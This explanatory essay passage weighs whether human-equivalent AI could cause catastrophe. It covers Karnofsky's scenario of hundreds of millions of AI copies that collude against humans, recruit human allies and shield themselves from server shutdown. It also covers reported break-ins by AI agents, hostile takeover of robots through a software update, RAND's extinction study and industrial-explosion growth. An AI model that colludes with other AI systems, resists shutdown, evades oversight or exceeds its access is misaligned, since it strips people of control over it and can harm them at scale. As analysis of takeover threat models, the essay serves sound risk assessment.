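Suppose somebody connects the purchasing AI, and it equals the office manager at everything she does on a computer. By the argument from equivalence, it could do whatever she could do from her desk. But she has never caused a catastrophe from there, and almost nobody else has either. About six billion people use the internet, including many clever ones and some malicious ones, so being equal to one of them is little evidence that the AI could cause a catastrophe.

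A few individuals have done serious damage with a computer. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop and a radio transmitter to send false commands to the pumps, spilling hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage into parks and rivers. That same year Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, released the ILOVEYOU worm, which reached millions of computers within days and cost their owners billions of dollars. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone. Boden also relied on inside knowledge and had to drive close enough to the pumps for his radio to work.

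Most people don't want a catastrophe, so this record reflects their motives as well as their abilities. But people who did want one have also fallen far short. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists, laboratories and a lot of money, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. One cult's failure doesn't prove that nobody could succeed, but it is hard to see why an AI equal to one member, without the laboratories, would do better.

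An argument from human-equivalent AI to catastrophe therefore needs another premise. Holden Karnofsky's premise is that there could be a great many such AIs.

### Many copies of one worker

In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that in about 2036 developers build the first AI that can do everything a remote worker can. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run many copies.

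His estimate needs two figures, which he adapts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could spend this on 300 million copies that each work for a year. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

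Both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same amount of training computation, there would be only 30 million copies. However, he says using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies than his figures do, presumably because training would also take more computation. The scenario also requires much cheaper computing. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of what the world produced in a year.

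Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, would make AI algorithms at least twice as good. Let r be the number of times the quality of the algorithms doubles when research effort doubles once. Better algorithms allow more copies, which do more research, and so on. If r is less than 1, the gains shrink with each round, and an initial doubling of the population eventually multiplies it by

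2^(1/(1 − r)).

This is 4 if r is 0.5, but 1,024 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of electricity. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research are consistent with r being below 1, but there is a good chance that it is above 1. Karnofsky's feedback loop is therefore plausible, but nobody knows r precisely enough to predict the loop's size.

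Karnofsky's comparison with skilled people on another planet is about a population of this size. If as many of them as there are people on Earth wanted to bring down our civilisation, it would not be very reassuring that they had only the internet. He expects AIs without bodies to recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he thinks a large population would find some way to protect itself, for instance with the help of its human allies.

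Karnofsky assumes that his 300 million AIs share an aim and cooperate, and this is what makes them dangerous. Three hundred million people would likewise need something like a shared government to fight a world war. The AIs would number only about a twentieth of the people who already use the internet, so if they were as varied and as busy with their own affairs as those people are, they would presumably add about a twentieth to whatever danger internet users already pose.

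Karnofsky uses the same assumption to answer people who expect rival AIs to keep each other in check. He considers this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if the AIs are willing to side with each other against humans, because then only the totals on each side matter.

### What another copy adds

A company that suddenly had a million new employees would struggle to give them useful work. Somebody would have to divide the tasks, put them in the right order and stop employees from undoing each other's work. AI managers could do some of this, and companies would probably have had years of practice with weaker systems, so the problem seems more likely to slow the AI copies down than to stop them. Scientific research may also be easier to divide than running a bank.

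But much of the work can't be finished on a computer. The copies might design ten thousand new drugs in a month, but a five-year trial would still take five years, no matter how many copies there were.

The first developer's lead might also last only a year or two, and governments would probably get involved well before it ended. Copies belonging to hostile governments would have different instructions and might work against each other. But this rivalry could also make a takeover easier. A government that feared an attack might put its AI in a guarded site with its own power supply and connect it to weapons, giving the AI a secure base it would otherwise have to obtain for itself.

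Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. This matters little when they divide up routine work, since if one copy can write a competent letter, a thousand copies can write a thousand of them. It matters much more when they check a plan. Suppose that n copies each estimate how likely the plan is to work, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average from

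n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. If ρ is 0.1, 300 million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. Ten good advisers are useful, but a mistake that all the copies share will survive any number of votes. Giving the copies different information, or using several different models, would reduce the correlation.

Large numbers also make secrecy harder. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a year, 300 million copies would give it away about 300 times. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but doubts they would make the whole world stop using AI. Events in 2026 support him so far, since AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their agents, paused some training and then went on releasing new models. People might react more strongly to evidence of a joint plan against them than to agents that misbehaved in a test.

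The similarity that makes copies worse at checking a plan also makes their accidents larger, because they can all make the same mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. A human buyer who misreads a safety label gets the wrong solvent for one workshop, but if ten thousand companies use the same purchasing AI, they could all get the wrong solvent in the same week.

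### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Karnofsky argues that a large enough population of AIs would find some way to win, without relying on any particular one. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined specific ways in detail. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by analysing how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

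They concluded that even a war in which an AI launched every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or through a deliberate, extreme change to the climate. But any of these scenarios would be immensely difficult for an AI to carry out, and none could happen by accident.

Extinction is a demanding standard. Vermeer notes that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A nuclear war that did not cause extinction could still be the worst event in human history. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the RAND study, AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

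Vermeer's team thinks an AI would need all of four things to cause extinction, including control of key physical systems and the ability to keep operating without human support. Matching a person's abilities would give it at most some of these. A human-equivalent AI might be as persuasive and secretive as a good con artist, but con artists don't control missile silos, and they depend on other people for food. Vermeer still considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

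Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people lose control of an AI, they will probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. If that is right, scattered survivors would be a much smaller obstacle to the AI than they would be to a sudden attack. But to stay in control for even ten years, the AI would need its computers to keep working.

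### Power, chips and repair

Computers on this scale break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians need new parts to repair these computers, and most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. People also have to maintain the power stations and power lines.

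An AI doesn't have to persuade these people to help, because they already do their jobs for their own reasons. But it would have a problem if its actions killed them, made them refuse to work or left nobody able to pay them. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have good reason to avoid a general catastrophe. It would lose that reason once machines could replace the workers, and an AI that didn't care about its own survival would never have had it.

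People can come to depend on the AI too. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep physical access to the hardware and the legal authority to switch a system off, but find doing so hard because it has no workable alternative.

Robots could in principle replace the technicians, but for now people make the robots, so an AI would need many people before it could do without them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Producing 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

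### An industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes how AI could come to do without them in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work in fully autonomous factories. With present physical technology and full automation of mental work, the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, extremely small machines built with nanotechnology would be able to make almost any structure that physics allows.

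In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. The nanotechnology stage is the most speculative because it depends on machines that nobody has built.

Output growing at an ordinary 3% a year would take nearly 80 years to increase tenfold, so it is a very large claim that even the stage with human workers could achieve this. People would have to become far more productive when an AI tells them what to do. The beginners in the laboratory trial did not clearly benefit from AI advice, and even if newer models help much more, physical steps such as waiting for glue to dry will take just as long. But this stage requires no deception, since companies and workers could take part openly because it paid well, as the painters and assistants did in the shop that Luna ran.

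For the robot stage, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar rate from economic statistics. Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers, as robots and computer chips. His main source was the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other.

Today there is little point in building factories faster than people can staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could invest nearly all its output in new capacity. Binder finds that such an economy would double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

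The start would be slower because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder expects the economy's overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years. His calculation assumes an AI that can do human mental work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to this.

Denain and Rivière's figures support the slow start. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The current world supply of precision gears for robot joints is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If capable robots set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

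At a constant 10 million a year, it would take about 350 years to make one robot for each of the world's 3.5 billion or so workers. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take eight or nine years. Whether robots can build more robots therefore matters far more than how many factories open in the first few years. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots, so their figures are not evidence for or against yearly doubling.

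Binder also considers the possibility that robots never learn some jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. This is a good answer to doubts about growth, but the AI systems directing an industrial explosion could still need people when it was well under way. If the remaining task were essential, such as repairing the machines that make chips, the whole economy would stop when people refused to do it.

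The robots' owners might also keep control of them, though control can change hands faster than factories can produce robots. RAND warns that a single software update could turn millions of robots already in use into bodies for hostile AI. It also says that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if applied properly.

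### Three thresholds

An AI could have some physical effect without being able to do large damage, meaning harm on the scale of a war or a long national power cut. It could also do large damage without having lasting independence, meaning the ability of AI systems to keep running, and to repair and replace their hardware, even if every person refused to help them. The table shows what each of these three thresholds requires besides an AI that equals a person at the relevant tasks.

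| Threshold | Further premises | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some physical effect | A channel to a willing person or an actuator and, for most purchases, some money and standing | AI systems have already done this |
| Large damage | Access to dangerous equipment or a great deal of human help; safeguards that fail; a harmful aim or a serious error | Agents have broken into real networks, but none has caused harm on this scale |
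| Lasting independence from people | Robots that can do every essential job; enough of them; AI control over them; time to build all this before people intervene | No existing system is close |

Many copies would make large damage easier, but one AI with access to critical systems might be enough. RAND has written an exercise scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Such an AI would not need to be smarter than the engineers who normally run the waterworks. The scenario illustrates how an AI might cause large damage, but it isn't evidence that any AI could gain this much access.

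Even then, a disruption might not spread. Sienicki and Sienicki write that backup equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency services can contain it. They stress that severe disruption is a much weaker claim than extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that each step between them needs its own argument.

The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The break-ins that companies disclosed that summer are a reason to take the risk of AI gaining access more seriously than was possible when the report was written. They are not evidence that an AI could resist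 a determined shutdown, let alone make its own chips.

People could also lose control without any disaster, while AI still depends on them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual process in which organisations hand over more and more decisions until they no longer have the knowledge or staff to take them back. The AI wouldn't need robots to maintain its computers, because people would keep doing it. A furniture company that had dismissed its last human buyer could still switch off its purchasing AI, but might have nobody left who knew how to order timber.
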